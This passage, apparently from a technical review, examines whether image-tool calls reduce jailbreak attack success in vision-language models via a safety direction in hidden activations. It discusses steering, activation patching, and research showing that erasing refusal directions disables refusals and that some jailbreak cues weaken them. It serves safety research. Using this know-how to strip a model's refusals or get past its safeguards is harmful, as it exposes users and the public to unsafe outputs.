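| Takehi and colleagues | the harmful question itself | an unsafe final answer | more |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | carrying out the harmful request | a call to the relevant tool | more |

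None of these experiments tested an earlier, unrelated tool call, so they don't refute the finding that one lowers the ASR. They do count against the broader idea that using an image tool makes a model safer, since people who give a model such a tool usually want it to work on the question they are asking. A direct comparison would use the same model, questions and judge, with the tool call before the harmful question in one condition and after it in the other.

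## Does an image-tool interaction move hidden activations toward a safety direction?

Tian and colleagues propose that an image-tool call moves hidden activations toward a safety direction, and that this movement is why the attack success rate (ASR) falls. They found that safe and unsafe answers are easier to distinguish using the model's hidden states after a tool call, and that the direction separating them hardly depends on the picture the tool returns. Their explanation requires the tool call to move the hidden states along that direction, but they don't report whether it does.

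### The image-tool shift

Let h(z) be the model's hidden state at some layer when it answers a harmful query z directly. Let u be a response-safety direction of length 1. Tian and colleagues define the safety score as the projection

S(z) = u · h(z),

so a higher score should mean a safer answer. They then consider the same query after an image-tool interaction, with the state taken at the same layer. The image-tool shift is the average change over n queries:

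v_tool = (1/n) × the sum of [h_tool(zᵢ) − h_direct(zᵢ)].

Each difference compares the same query with and without the earlier exchange, so the effects of the query's topic and wording largely cancel out. The remaining difference is the average effect of the earlier exchange.

The hypothesis is that u · v_tool is greater than zero. This number equals the average safety score after the tool call minus the average score for direct answers. If the scores average 1.2 for direct answers and 1.7 after the tool call, u · v_tool is 0.5. If the second average is 0.9, u · v_tool is −0.3, and the tool call has moved the states away from safety.

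### The threshold theorem

Tian and colleagues prove that a shift toward safety cannot raise the ASR, assuming that the model gives an unsafe answer whenever the score is below a threshold τ and that the tool call adds the same vector, αv_tool, to every query's state. The strength α is zero or more, and α = 1 gives the shift as measured.

The shift raises every score by αδ, where δ = u · v_tool is positive by assumption. A query therefore gets an unsafe answer after the shift only if S(z) + αδ < τ, or equivalently S(z) < τ − αδ. Since this cut-off is no higher than τ, any query that gets an unsafe answer after the shift also got one before it, so the ASR cannot rise. It falls by the share of queries whose original scores were at least τ − αδ but below τ.

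For example, ten queries might have the scores −2.1, −1.4, −0.4, −0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.8, with a threshold of 0. Four scores are below the threshold, so the ASR is 40%. The table shows how those four scores change as the shift grows. The other six move further above the threshold.

| Shift αδ | The four lowest scores | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.1, −1.4, −0.4, −0.2 | 40% |
| 0.1 | −2.0, −1.3, −0.3, −0.1 | 40% |
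| 0.5 | −1.6, −0.9, 0.1, 0.3 | 20% |
| 1.0 | −1.1, −0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 20% |
| 1.5 | −0.6, 0.1, 1.1, 1.3 | 10% |

A shift of 0.5 halves the ASR because two queries were just below the threshold. Doubling the shift to 1.0 doesn't lower the ASR further, because no query started between −1.0 and −0.5. Tian and colleagues likewise expect the tool call to change the outcome mainly for borderline queries. They also prove a version without a sharp threshold, in which the chance of an unsafe answer falls smoothly as the score rises.

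The theorem is nearly self-evident, just as it is clear that no more students will fail if a teacher adds the same number of marks to every exam and leaves the pass mark alone. It applies to a real model only if its assumptions hold, and the ten scores show what happens when they don't.

If the tool call raises every score by 0.5 but also raises the threshold to 0.5, the ASR stays at 40%. If the threshold rises to 1.0, the ASR goes up to 50%, even though every state has moved toward safety.

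The shift may also differ between queries, so a positive average shift does not guarantee a lower ASR. Suppose the four highest scores rise by 1.6, the two scores just above the threshold fall by 0.7, and the other four don't change. The average change is still 0.5, so u · v_tool is positive, but six queries are now below the threshold and the ASR is 60%.

### What the researchers measured

Tian and colleagues fitted two response-safety directions for Qwen3-VL-8B, one to direct answers and one to answers after a tool call. They varied the image the tool returned, using its real output, smiling people, a crashed car, solid black, solid white and noise.

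| Measurement | Result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best AUC for direct answers | 0.850 (layer 22) | whether safety is readable |
| Best AUC after the tool call | 0.942 (layer 27) | whether safety is readable |
| Average cosine similarity between the directions from the six picture variants | 0.983 (lowest 0.970) | whether the direction is stable |
| AUC when the direction from the real output is applied to the other five variants | 0.914 | whether the direction is stable |
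| Share of variance along the first principal component | 40.3% | whether the variation is concentrated |
| u · v_tool | not reported | whether the states moved toward safety |

If it holds up, the higher AUC after the tool call means the scores separate safe from unsafe cases better, but it doesn't show that activations moved toward safety. Suppose two safe cases score 1 and 3 without the tool, and two unsafe cases score 0 and 2, for an AUC of 0.75. After the tool call, the safe cases score −1 and 0, and the unsafe cases score −3 and −2. The AUC rises to 1, but every score has fallen, by an average of 3.

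Tian and colleagues treat better readability as a prediction of their hypothesis, but it doesn't follow from their formula. Adding the same vector to every state keeps the scores in the same order, so it can change the AUC only if some answers change from unsafe to safe or the reverse. If the tool call makes the two groups easier to separate by more than these changes explain, it must affect different queries differently, which the theorem rules out.

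A cosine similarity of 0.983 is an angle of about 11 degrees, so the six directions nearly coincide. This agrees with the behavioural finding that the returned picture matters little. But all six directions come from conversations with a tool call, so comparing them can't show what the call changed. Tian and colleagues don't report the cosine similarity between the direction for direct answers and the direction after a tool call.

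That comparison matters because a direction can be stable within one setting but different in another. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted harmful-request directions in eight text models, separately for ordinary conversation and for requests with tools. Within a setting, directions fitted on separate halves of the requests had cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.99. Between the two settings, the similarity was 0.22 to 0.71. If the response-safety direction changes this much when a VLM uses an image tool, a shift toward safety along one version of u might be a shift away from safety along the other.

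The first principal component is almost parallel to the safety direction, with a projection of 0.993. Tian and colleagues call this a near-one-dimensional safety axis, a generous description given that almost 60% of the variance lies along other components. They don't give the matching figure for direct answers. Their plot of the scores shows a substantial number near the threshold. The theorem requires such borderline cases for the ASR to fall, but their presence doesn't show that the tool moved any of them across the threshold.

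### How far to trust these figures

Using the same 202 questions in every condition helps when comparing ASRs, but it makes the stability tests easier to pass. A question that got an unsafe answer when the tool returned a white picture probably also got one when it returned a black picture. The six directions therefore come from much the same split of questions into safe and unsafe answers, and any accident in that split would appear in all of them. The transfer AUC of 0.914 shows that the direction carries over to new returned pictures, but not that it carries over to new questions.

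The direction may also partly represent the subject of the question. If the model usually refuses requests about malware and fraud but answers requests for legal and financial advice, a direction that separates crime from professional advice will also separate safe responses from unsafe ones. The subject might well be the largest source of variation among the hidden states.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* when they tried to predict a model's choice of tool from its hidden states. On one benchmark, a sentence encoder given only the request identified the right tool about as well as the hidden states did. They therefore also tested within a set of airline tools, which all share one topic. The equivalent checks for the image-tool study would be to predict the judge's verdict from the question alone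 and to calculate the AUC within each category of question.

The model also gave few unsafe answers after the tool call, about 45 at an ASR of 22.3%. Only some of these were in the held-out set, whose size Tian and colleagues don't give. If they held out 30% of the questions, the set contained about 14 unsafe answers. Moving one of those from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower the AUC by 1/14, or about 0.07, while the whole gap between the two conditions is 0.092.

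The groups also change with the model's behaviour. The tool call may make the model refuse some harmful requests that it would otherwise have answered, leaving unsafe answers that are mostly about finance and law and are easier to tell apart from the refusals. The better AUC would then be a result of the change in behaviour and could not explain it.

Choosing the best layer inflates both AUCs somewhat. Comparing them partly cancels this bias, though it is probably larger after the tool call, where there are fewer unsafe answers. Tian and colleagues plot every layer and describe the readout as stronger after the tool call, so the choice of layer is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

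They also don't say which token's hidden state they used. If the token was in the answer rather than the prompt, the projection would partly reflect a refusal the model had already begun to write.

### The missing measurement

Calculating u · v_tool would take little extra work, because Tian and colleagues already had hidden states for both conditions. Gupta and Chakraborty made a similar paired measurement in the same model, comparing its projections under ordinary and cautious instructions. The best AUCs can't replace this calculation, because they come from different layers and from directions fitted separately to each condition.

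The researchers would have to fit the direction within one condition and use that same direction for both. If they pooled all the answers instead, more of the safe answers would come from conversations with a tool call, so the average safe state would contain more of whatever a tool call adds. The direction would then point partly toward "has used a tool", and u · v_tool could be positive even if the tool had no effect on safety.

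Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give another reason to keep the direction fixed in *Tool Specifications Matter*. They studied text models with tools available for the request itself, and fitted a harmful-request direction on ordinary chat prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, this direction had an AUC of 0.927 on chat prompts, but 0.740 once the prompts included an agent's instructions and tool descriptions. A direction fitted on the agent prompts reached 0.834, so refitting would hide part of the drop. The original direction still had an AUC of 0.916 on chat prompts padded to about the same length, so length explained little of the drop.

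Pan and colleagues also calculated the same kind of shift as v_tool. They described the same tools to the model in a structured data format and in plain text, then averaged the difference in hidden state over paired prompts. For harmful requests, the shift toward the structured format had a negative cosine similarity with the harmful-request direction at every layer, so the format moved the states away from the side associated with refusal. For harmless requests, the similarity was negative in the early layers but positive in the later ones, so in this case the shift varied with the query.

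Rodríguez and colleagues presented the same harmful requests as conversation and as tasks to carry out with tools. To measure the shift between the two versions, they projected the models' activations for each onto a harmful-request direction. In seven of the eight models, the tool version had the lower projection for 81% to 100% of the requests. On its own, this looks like strong evidence that tools make requests seem less harmful to the models.

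They then measured the displacement along 400 random directions in each model, dividing it by the states' standard deviation along each direction. In every model, the displacement along the harmful-request direction fell between the 26th and 60th percentiles of the random directions. In Qwen3-8B, it was 0.74 standard deviations, compared with 1.11 along a typical random direction. Tools had moved the states a long way, but no further along the harmful-request direction than along an arbitrary one. The image-tool study would need the same comparison to show that a positive u · v_tool reflects a shift toward safety in particular.

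Their results are also evidence against a fixed threshold for refusal. At similar projections, the models refused less often when they had tools. Among the third of requests with the lowest harm projections, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools. Part of this gap may exist because the researchers detected refusals differently in the two settings, but they conclude that tools changed how perceived harm led to refusal.

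Neither study tested an earlier, unrelated tool call, so these results don't predict the sign of u · v_tool for Tian and colleagues, which has to be measured. Tools can evidently make a model more or less safe, since Takehi and colleagues found more failures when VLMs used image tools on the harmful request itself.

### What else the shift may contain

The image-tool shift reflects every average difference between the two conditions, including that the model has just called a tool. Several studies from 2026 suggest that a tool call alone could strongly affect the activations.

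*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of coding prompts that differ in a single verb. For example, Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" one. The researchers averaged the difference in hidden state at layer 24 over 300 pairs. This layer is close to those where Tian and colleagues got their best AUCs. Adding the averaged vector at the last prompt token produced a tool call for every held-out "discuss"-type prompt, and subtracting it stopped the call for every "write"-type prompt.

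The same vector worked in long conversations that already contained tool calls. Adding it produced a call at 70% of the points where the model would otherwise have replied in text, while a random vector of the same length never did. Subtracting it stopped 36.7% of the calls the model would have made. The instructions on how to format a call also created a strong tendency to make one. A model that has just been through an image-tool interaction may therefore still tend to call a tool when the harmful question arrives.

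Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, found a direction for whether to call a tool in each of five models, one of which accepts images. Steering strongly against tool use reduced the call rate to zero in all five, and steering equally strongly toward it raised the rate to 100% in four and 82% in the fifth. In the model they examined most closely, steering hardly changed which tool the model picked.

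The choice between tools also corresponds to directions in a model's hidden activations. Wu and colleagues averaged the hidden states for two or three example requests per tool, then used the difference between two tools' averages to steer the model from one tool to the other. In eight models, this switched the call to the intended tool for 56% to 78% of tool pairs. Random vectors of the same length switched at most 3 of the 210 pairs.

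In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) built separate vectors for running code, searching and asking the user a question. The vectors changed how often five models used these tools, but the models' internal features for each tool were largely distinct. The features for an image tool may be different again, so directions from text tools are only a rough guide to what v_tool contains.

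A tool-use component at right angles to u would not affect the safety score, but the two could overlap for reasons unrelated to refusal. If the earlier puzzle leads the model to describe the harmful picture instead of answering, the judge would count that as safe, and the response-safety direction would partly represent a tendency to describe pictures.

Researchers could use the text-only control to separate these possibilities by calculating the average shift after a text-only turn, v_text, in the same way as v_tool. The text-only turn barely changed the ASR, so if Tian and colleagues are right, u · v_text should be close to zero and u · v_tool clearly positive. If the two were equally large, movement along u could not explain why only the image tool lowered the ASR.

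## Does steering show that this shift makes the model safer?

Tian and colleagues also steered Qwen3-VL-8B along their response-safety directions, and the attack success rate (ASR) moved as they expected each time. This is fairly good evidence that a direction fitted to direct answers can change the model's answers. It is much weaker evidence about the tool call, because they never steered with the shift that the tool call produces.

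### The five interventions

At layer 27 of 36, Tian and colleagues added the vector

Δh = λu_direct + μu_tool

to the hidden state of every token. Here u_direct is the response-safety direction fitted to direct answers, and u_tool is the one fitted to answers after a tool call. Both have length 1, and the coefficients λ and μ set how much of each to add. The researchers chose the layer and coefficients on a validation split and measured the ASR on held-out questions. Because the ASR drifts between identical runs, they compared each result with an unsteered run from the same batch.

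| Condition | Steering | ASR without steering (%) | ASR with steering (%) | Change in points | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | add u_direct | 36.6 | 23.8 | −12.9 | sufficiency |
| After the image tool | subtract u_direct | 24.8 | 31.7 | +6.9 | necessity |
| After the image tool | add u_direct | 19.8 | 11.9 | −7.9 | sufficiency |
| Direct answer | add u_tool | 36.6 | 34.5 | −2.1 | specificity |
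| After the image tool | subtract u_tool | 21.0 | 26.4 | +5.4 | specificity |

The change in the top row is 12.9 rather than 12.8 because of rounding. Tian and colleagues describe the effect of adding u_direct after the tool call as U-shaped, so more steering did not always lower the ASR. They limit their conclusions to the "non-degenerate dose range", which suggests that some doses damaged the output.

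### Sufficiency, necessity and specificity

Sufficiency here means that adding a direction is enough to lower the ASR. Adding u_direct to direct answers lowered it by 12.9 points, close to the 11.9-point fall from tool calls in the behavioural tests. Tian and colleagues point out this similarity, but the size of the fall from steering depends on the dose they chose. The experiment also uses no tool. It steers direct answers with a direction taken from direct answers, so it could have given the same result even if tool calls had no effect on safety.

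Necessity means that the lower ASR after a tool call depends on the direction. Subtracting u_direct raised the ASR by 6.9 points, which is 58% of the 11.8-point gap between the unsteered rates of 36.6% and 24.8%. Subtracting more or less of u_direct would give a different percentage, so this result doesn't establish that 58% of the tool's effect passes through u_direct.

Subtraction can undo a safety gain even when the tool call did not move any state along the direction. In the earlier example with ten queries, the five lowest safety scores were −2.1, −1.4, −0.4, −0.2 and 0.3, and the four below the threshold of 0 got unsafe answers. If a tool call leaves every score unchanged but lowers the threshold to −0.5, only two queries get unsafe answers. Subtracting 0.6 from every score then pushes two more queries below the new threshold, which returns the ASR to 40%.

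Specificity usually means that one direction produces an effect and other vectors of the same length don't. Tian and colleagues instead use the word to compare the effects of u_tool in the two conditions. Adding u_tool barely helped direct answers, but subtracting it after a tool call raised the ASR. They conclude that the directions work differently in the two conditions and that there is no universal safety vector.

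This conclusion is reasonable, but it creates a problem for the simplest version of their hypothesis. If a tool call lowers the ASR by moving states along u_tool, moving direct-answer states along u_tool should lower it too. The dose may have been too small, or u_tool may only work in combination with something else that the tool call changes. For example, the later layers may respond differently to the same projection after a tool call. Rodríguez and colleagues found a similar pattern in text models, which refused less often at similar harm projections when they had tools. In that case, the shift along u_tool would be only part of the explanation.

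### Which direction lowered the attack success rate?

According to the paper's appendix, each plotted series of interventions combined a varying amount of u_tool with a fixed amount of u_direct, although the table suggests that the researchers changed one direction at a time. The fixed amount was +0.5 for direct answers and for the sufficiency test after a tool call, and −0.5 for the necessity test after a tool call.

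These three series have the same names as the table's first three rows. If the rows summarise them, the fall from 36.6% to 23.8% may come from a mixture of both directions, and the steady decline the paper reports would be a response to u_tool rather than u_direct. That would be hard to reconcile with the nearly flat response when the researchers added u_tool to direct answers, unless u_tool has an effect only when mixed with some u_direct. The rows may instead come from separate runs that the appendix doesn't describe.

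Four runs on direct answers would resolve this: one without steering, one with u_direct, one with u_tool and one with both. Knowing the angle between u_direct and u_tool would also help. If the two directions overlapped substantially, adding u_tool would also raise the projection on u_direct and should lower the ASR. So if the steering strengths were comparable, the small effect of u_tool could mean that the directions are far apart.

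### How many answers changed?

Tian and colleagues don't appear to state the size of the test set, so the counts and intervals in this part are calculated from the published percentages. The three u_direct results fit a set of 101 questions, half of the 202 used in the behavioural tests. Unsafe answers would then have fallen from 37 to 24, risen from 25 to 32 in the necessity test (a 6.9-point rise), and fallen from 20 to 12.

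The same percentages also fit 202 questions, with every count doubled. The unsteered rates of 24.8% and 19.8% support this reading, because they match two of the five identical runs on the full sample. But a test on all 202 questions would be hard to call held-out unless the researchers had fitted and tuned the directions on other questions. The u_tool results fit neither 101 nor 202 questions, perhaps because they are averages over several runs or doses.

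| Steering | Change in points | 95% interval with 101 questions | 95% interval with 202 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, add u_direct | −12.9 | −25.4 to −0.3 | −21.7 to −4.0 |
| After the tool, subtract u_direct | +6.9 | −5.4 to +19.3 | −1.8 to +15.7 |
| After the tool, add u_direct | −7.9 | −17.9 to +2.1 | −15.0 to −0.8 |

These intervals treat the steered and unsteered runs as separate samples of questions. Both runs presumably used the same questions, so a paired comparison could be more precise, but that requires knowing how many answers changed in each direction. If seven answers became unsafe and none became safe, chance alone would produce a result this lopsided about 1.6% of the time. If ten became unsafe and three became safe, the net change would still be seven, but the probability would be about 9%. Runs with the same setup already give different answers, so some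 answers probably changed in each direction.

The results after the tool call are more convincing when taken together. The ASR was 31.7% with u_direct subtracted and 11.9% with it added, a gap of 19.8 points. With 101 questions, the 95% interval for this gap is about 9 to 31 points. The two rates come from different batches, but the gap is also much larger than the 7.4-point spread of the five identical runs. Steering with u_direct therefore probably changed the model's answers, although u_tool may have been part of the mixture.

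Tian and colleagues also take the similar sizes of the two effects, 7.9 and 6.9 points, as a sign that the direction accounts for part of the tool's benefit. With 101 questions, these effects amount to eight answers and seven. Even a precise match would only show that adding and subtracting the direction change the ASR by about the same amount.

### What the experiments leave out

The most important omission is the image-tool shift, v_tool. Tian and colleagues state that they do not claim to inject it, and they do not report whether the tool call moves states along the directions they did inject.

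They also report no results for random directions, harmless requests or the coherence of the steered text. They added the vector at every token, so it could disrupt the reply as the model wrote it. A judge may well count garbled text as safe, as happened with Llama-4-Maverick's faulty outputs, so this disruption could explain a lower ASR. It is a less natural explanation for a higher ASR, but a disturbance could weaken refusal and still leave the text fluent. Tests with random directions would show how often this happens. *EmoRSS* (2026), a study of needless refusals in text models, reports larger effects from its refusal direction than from random directions.

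The steering coefficients in the image-tool study are hard to interpret without the typical length of the hidden states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the coefficient needed to produce refusals varied by an order of magnitude between models and reached 2,000 in Gemma 2 2B. It is also unclear whether the vectors added in the image-tool study were larger or smaller than the shift that a tool call causes.

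In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) show why this comparison matters. They gave Llama ten examples of English-to-Spanish translation, with either correct or shuffled answers. Qwen's task was to put verbs into the past tense. They then tried to restore correct behaviour on the shuffled prompts by adding a steering vector built from prompts with correct answers.

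The steering vectors worked well, but they were 26 times as long as the natural difference between the two prompts in Llama and 77 times as long in Qwen. The researchers compared their effect with the gain from replacing the last token's state with the correct one at the chosen layer and all later layers. At full length, the vectors produced 82% of this gain in Llama and 54% in Qwen. Scaled down to the length of the natural difference, they produced less than 2% in both models. The experiment covers one task per model, chosen because steering worked well on it, but it still shows that a large vector can control a behaviour without reproducing the change that normally causes it.

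Their results also suggest that random directions aren't a sufficient control. In Qwen, the intended vector produced 54% of the reference gain, while a random vector of the same length produced only 18%. But three other vectors built from real activations, including one for a different task, produced 61% to 67%, which suggests that the gain wasn't specific to the intended vector. A fair control for u_direct would therefore include directions built from other real contrasts, such as between questions on different subjects.

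*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) calls a successful steering vector a "control handle". A researcher can use it to change the behaviour, but it may combine several concepts, and other vectors may work equally well. Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take about half the claims to mean more than the evidence supports.

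Tian and colleagues say that they have not fully proved causal mediation, and they describe their results as "partial mechanistic support". That description is fair if it means that u_direct affects safety. It is generous for the evidence about tool calls, because none of the five interventions transfers or removes anything that the tool call itself added to the hidden states.

### Mediation and activation patching

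In the mediation claim, the tool call is the cause, the ASR is the outcome, and the projection onto a safety direction is the proposed mediator, meaning the variable through which the cause affects the outcome. *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes the indirect effect, which goes through the mediator, from the direct effect, which doesn't.

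In a neural network, researchers can set the mediator themselves, usually by activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting some of its activations with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, the overwritten activations carry information about the landmark. The researcher doesn't have to choose a strength for the patch, as they would when adding a vector, because every value comes from a real run.

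For the image-tool study, patching can go in either direction. Copying activations from the tool run into the direct run tests whether those activations are sufficient to lower the ASR. Copying activations from the direct run into the tool run tests whether the tool run's activations are necessary to keep the ASR low. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of patch to study safety in three VLMs. The models had to judge whether a picture and a question were safe together. In one pair of prompts, the safe version asked whether the user could plug in a computer, and the unsafe version asked the same about a finger. The researchers copied states between the two versions and calculated how much of the gap between their verdicts each patch closed.

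Patching the changed word or image region worked in the earlier layers, while patching the last input token worked in the later ones. At the last token, adding the average safe-minus-unsafe difference from other examples had a similar effect in the late layers. These results suggest that the last input token is a sensible place to test a late layer such as layer 27, but they don't show how a VLM comes to refuse, because the models gave yes-or-no verdicts rather than free answers. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) patches Qwen3-VL, among other models, so the technique can be used on this model family.

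### Resetting one component after a tool call

The mediation test outlined earlier keeps the tool call but undoes its effect on one projection. For each harmful query, a researcher would record the state h_direct without the tool call and h_tool with it, at the same layer and query token. The patched state in the tool run would be

h′ = h_tool + [(h_direct − h_tool) · u]u,

where u is the safety direction. This returns the projection to its direct-answer value and leaves the rest of the state as the tool call made it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, analyse patches of this form, and ShiftDC applied the same idea to the effect of adding an image.

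With u = (0.6, 0.8) again, suppose the direct state is (2, 1) and the tool state is (1, 3). Their projections onto u are 2 and 3. Subtracting u from the tool state gives (0.4, 2.2) and resets its projection to 2, the same as in the direct run.

The share of the tool's benefit that passes through the projection is then

share = (ASR after the reset − ASR with the tool) / (ASR for direct answers − ASR with the tool).

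With the behavioural results for Qwen3-VL-8B, the two unpatched rates would be 34.2% and 22.3%. If the reset raised the ASR from 22.3% to 28.3%, the share would be 6.0/11.9, or about half. In the example where the tool call lowered the threshold without changing the scores, the reset would have no effect and the share would be 0, whereas subtracting a fixed amount had wrongly suggested that the direction explained everything.

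The reverse test gives a direct run the projection from the tool run:

h′ = h_direct + [(h_tool − h_direct) · u]u.

In the same example, this turns (2, 1) into (2.6, 1.8). If moving along u is enough to make the model safer, the ASR should fall without any tool call. Together, the two tests can distinguish several explanations.

| Reset after the tool call | Reverse test on direct answers | Likely explanation |
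|---|---|---|
| ASR rises | ASR falls | the component carries at least part of the tool's effect |
| ASR rises | little change | the component matters, but only together with something else the tool call changes |
| little change | ASR falls | the component can lower the ASR, but something else can do the same job |
| little change | little change | the effect doesn't pass through this component at the tested place |

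The published results for u_tool resemble a rise after the reset and little change in the reverse test, although the experiments steered the model by chosen amounts rather than amounts that occur naturally. Heimersheim and Nanda note that other parts of a network sometimes compensate when one is disabled, so the component's usual role could be larger than a small change after the reset suggests.

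### Where to patch, and what to compare

The two conversations have different lengths, so only the tokens of the harmful query have exact counterparts in both. Resetting the component at those tokens in one layer may not be enough, because later layers can restore it by attending to the tool exchange. The researcher should therefore repeat the reset at all later layers. Once the two replies differ, their tokens no longer match, but the researcher could still use the average shift along u as an approximate correction.

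Replacing the entire state of the same tokens would provide a useful reference, which Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend because it requires no fitting. If this also leaves the ASR low, most of the effect doesn't pass through that state, and a failed reset along u would be unsurprising. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching a state's orthogonal components add up to the effect of patching the whole state. One component can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state when the others have opposing effects. In one of their examples, patching along a direction trained to change a model's verdict on a film review moved the verdict three times as far as patching the whole state. A larger effect doesn't mean that the direction captures the mechanism better.

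*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that a patch along a single direction can mislead even when its values are natural. Suppose a state has two numbers. The first is 0 for direct answers and 1 after a tool call, but later layers ignore it. The second affects later layers but is 0 in both cases. Patching the direct state with the tool-call value along (0.71, 0.71) moves it from (0, 0) to about (0.5, 0.5). This may alter the answer by changing the second number, which the tool call itself never changes. One check is to remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore and see whether the patch still works. Here it would not, because the remaining part has the same value in both runs.

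The controls described for steering also apply to patching. They include testing random, shuffled-label and other real directions, as well as harmless requests, and reading the replies. Patching between two identical tool runs would show how much the ASR changes by chance.

The ASR is a coarse measure for these tests. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that yes-or-no measures miss changes that stop short of a threshold and exaggerate those that cross it. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the first tokens of 17 refusal phrases, and compares the effect of each candidate neuron with the effects of 300 control neurons. The image-tool study could use a similar refusal score alongside the ASR. Using all 1,680 MM-SafetyBench questions instead of 202 would also cut the sampling error to about a third of its current size, but measuring the drift would still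 require repeated runs.

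## Can one direction account for safety refusals?

A single direction can predict refusals well and often control them, but several experiments suggest that refusal involves more than one dimension of the hidden states. Nearly all of these experiments used text models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so their findings would still need to be tested in VLMs. Most of the results are also consistent with some version of the single-direction account.

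### A cone of refusal directions

Arditi and colleagues found one direction per model that caused refusals when added and prevented them when erased. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for others that pass the same tests. They optimised directions for their effect on the model's replies, rather than taking a difference in means, and penalised changes to its answers to harmless requests. This gave single directions with fewer side effects. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing the difference-in-means direction lowered the score on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, from 55.8 to 47.8, while erasing the optimised direction lowered it to 51.4.

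The researchers then searched for whole cones of directions. A cone with N dimensions contains every vector

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N,

where the b's are unit vectors at right angles to each other, no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With two b's, the cone is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows. With three, it is like the corner of a room, with the b's running along the three edges. If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the direction (0.6, 0.8) is in the cone and (0.6, −0.8) is not. The rule excludes negative λ's because moving backwards along one of the b's would weaken refusal.

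Wollschläger and colleagues tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and found cones of up to five dimensions in every model. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had little effect, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

However, a single mechanism can produce a cone. Suppose the later layers produce a refusal whenever a state's two numbers add up to more than 4. Refusal then depends on a single direction, (0.71, 0.71). The model refuses a harmful request with the state (3, 3) and answers a harmless one with the state (1, 1). Erasing b₁ turns (3, 3) into (0, 3), which sums to 3, so the model answers. Erasing b₂ has the same effect. Adding three units of either to (1, 1) gives a sum of 5, so the model refuses. Every other direction in the cone also passes both tests, although the later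 layers respond to only one direction.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the directions differ. The researchers sampled several directions from a four-dimensional cone in Gemma 2 2B and kept the most effective one for each prompt. This worked better than the same number of random retries with a single direction, which suggests that different prompts respond to different directions. The advantage disappeared as the number of tries grew.

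### Why right angles do not guarantee independence

Erasing one of two perpendicular directions doesn't change the projection on the other at that layer. But it can change that projection at the next layer, which may use the component along the first direction to update the component along the second. Suppose a state has a component of 4 along v and 1 along r, and the next layer adds half of the v component to the r component. The r component normally becomes 3, but it stays at 1 if a researcher erases v first.

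Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction between the difference in means and a refusal direction they found at right angles to it. On 128 harmful instructions, erasing either direction weakened the other in the later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, under which erasing either direction must leave the hidden states' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer examined.

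Several directions nearly met this criterion and still affected refusal more than random vectors did, although the effect shrank as the researchers searched for more such directions. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of these directions together had a larger effect, and erasing four or more outperformed erasing the difference-in-means direction. Erasing several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain.

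This is good evidence that the difference in means misses part of what controls refusal, but weaker evidence for separate mechanisms. In the example with the sum, b₁ and b₂ don't affect each other's projections, and erasing both lowers the sum further than erasing one, yet refusal still depends on a single direction. A fairer test would compare the set with the best single direction anyone can find, not just with the difference in means. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they optimised all their directions for the same target replies, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

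### One dominant dimension and several smaller ones

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, a different group from the one behind *Tool Specifications Matter*, studied what a model learns when developers train it to refuse jailbreaks. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and compared its hidden states before and after, using the approximation

h(after) ≈ W h(before) + b.

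They then split the change, W − I, into components at right angles to each other, ordered by size. (I is the matrix that leaves a state as it was.) If the sizes are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the number of dimensions is the smallest k for which

(σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (the sum of all the σ²) ≥ τ,

where τ is a chosen share of the change. With sizes of 3, 1 and 1, the squares are 9, 1 and 1. The first component accounts for 82% of the total and the first two for 91%, so the change has one dimension if τ is 80% and two if τ is 90%. Whether one direction is enough can therefore depend on how much of the change a researcher wants to explain.

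After supervised fine-tuning, one component was enough in the first ten layers at every threshold tested. The number of components needed peaked around layer 20 and fell back to one at the final layer. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies instead, the number kept rising until the final layer.

The largest component predicted refusals accurately in the later layers, and removing it at layer 25 left the fine-tuned model unable to refuse. A smaller component at layer 14 responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical" and weakened the largest component in later layers. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks, and strengthened the largest component. Removing a third smaller component stopped the model from refusing one family of jailbreaks but did not affect its refusals of other families.

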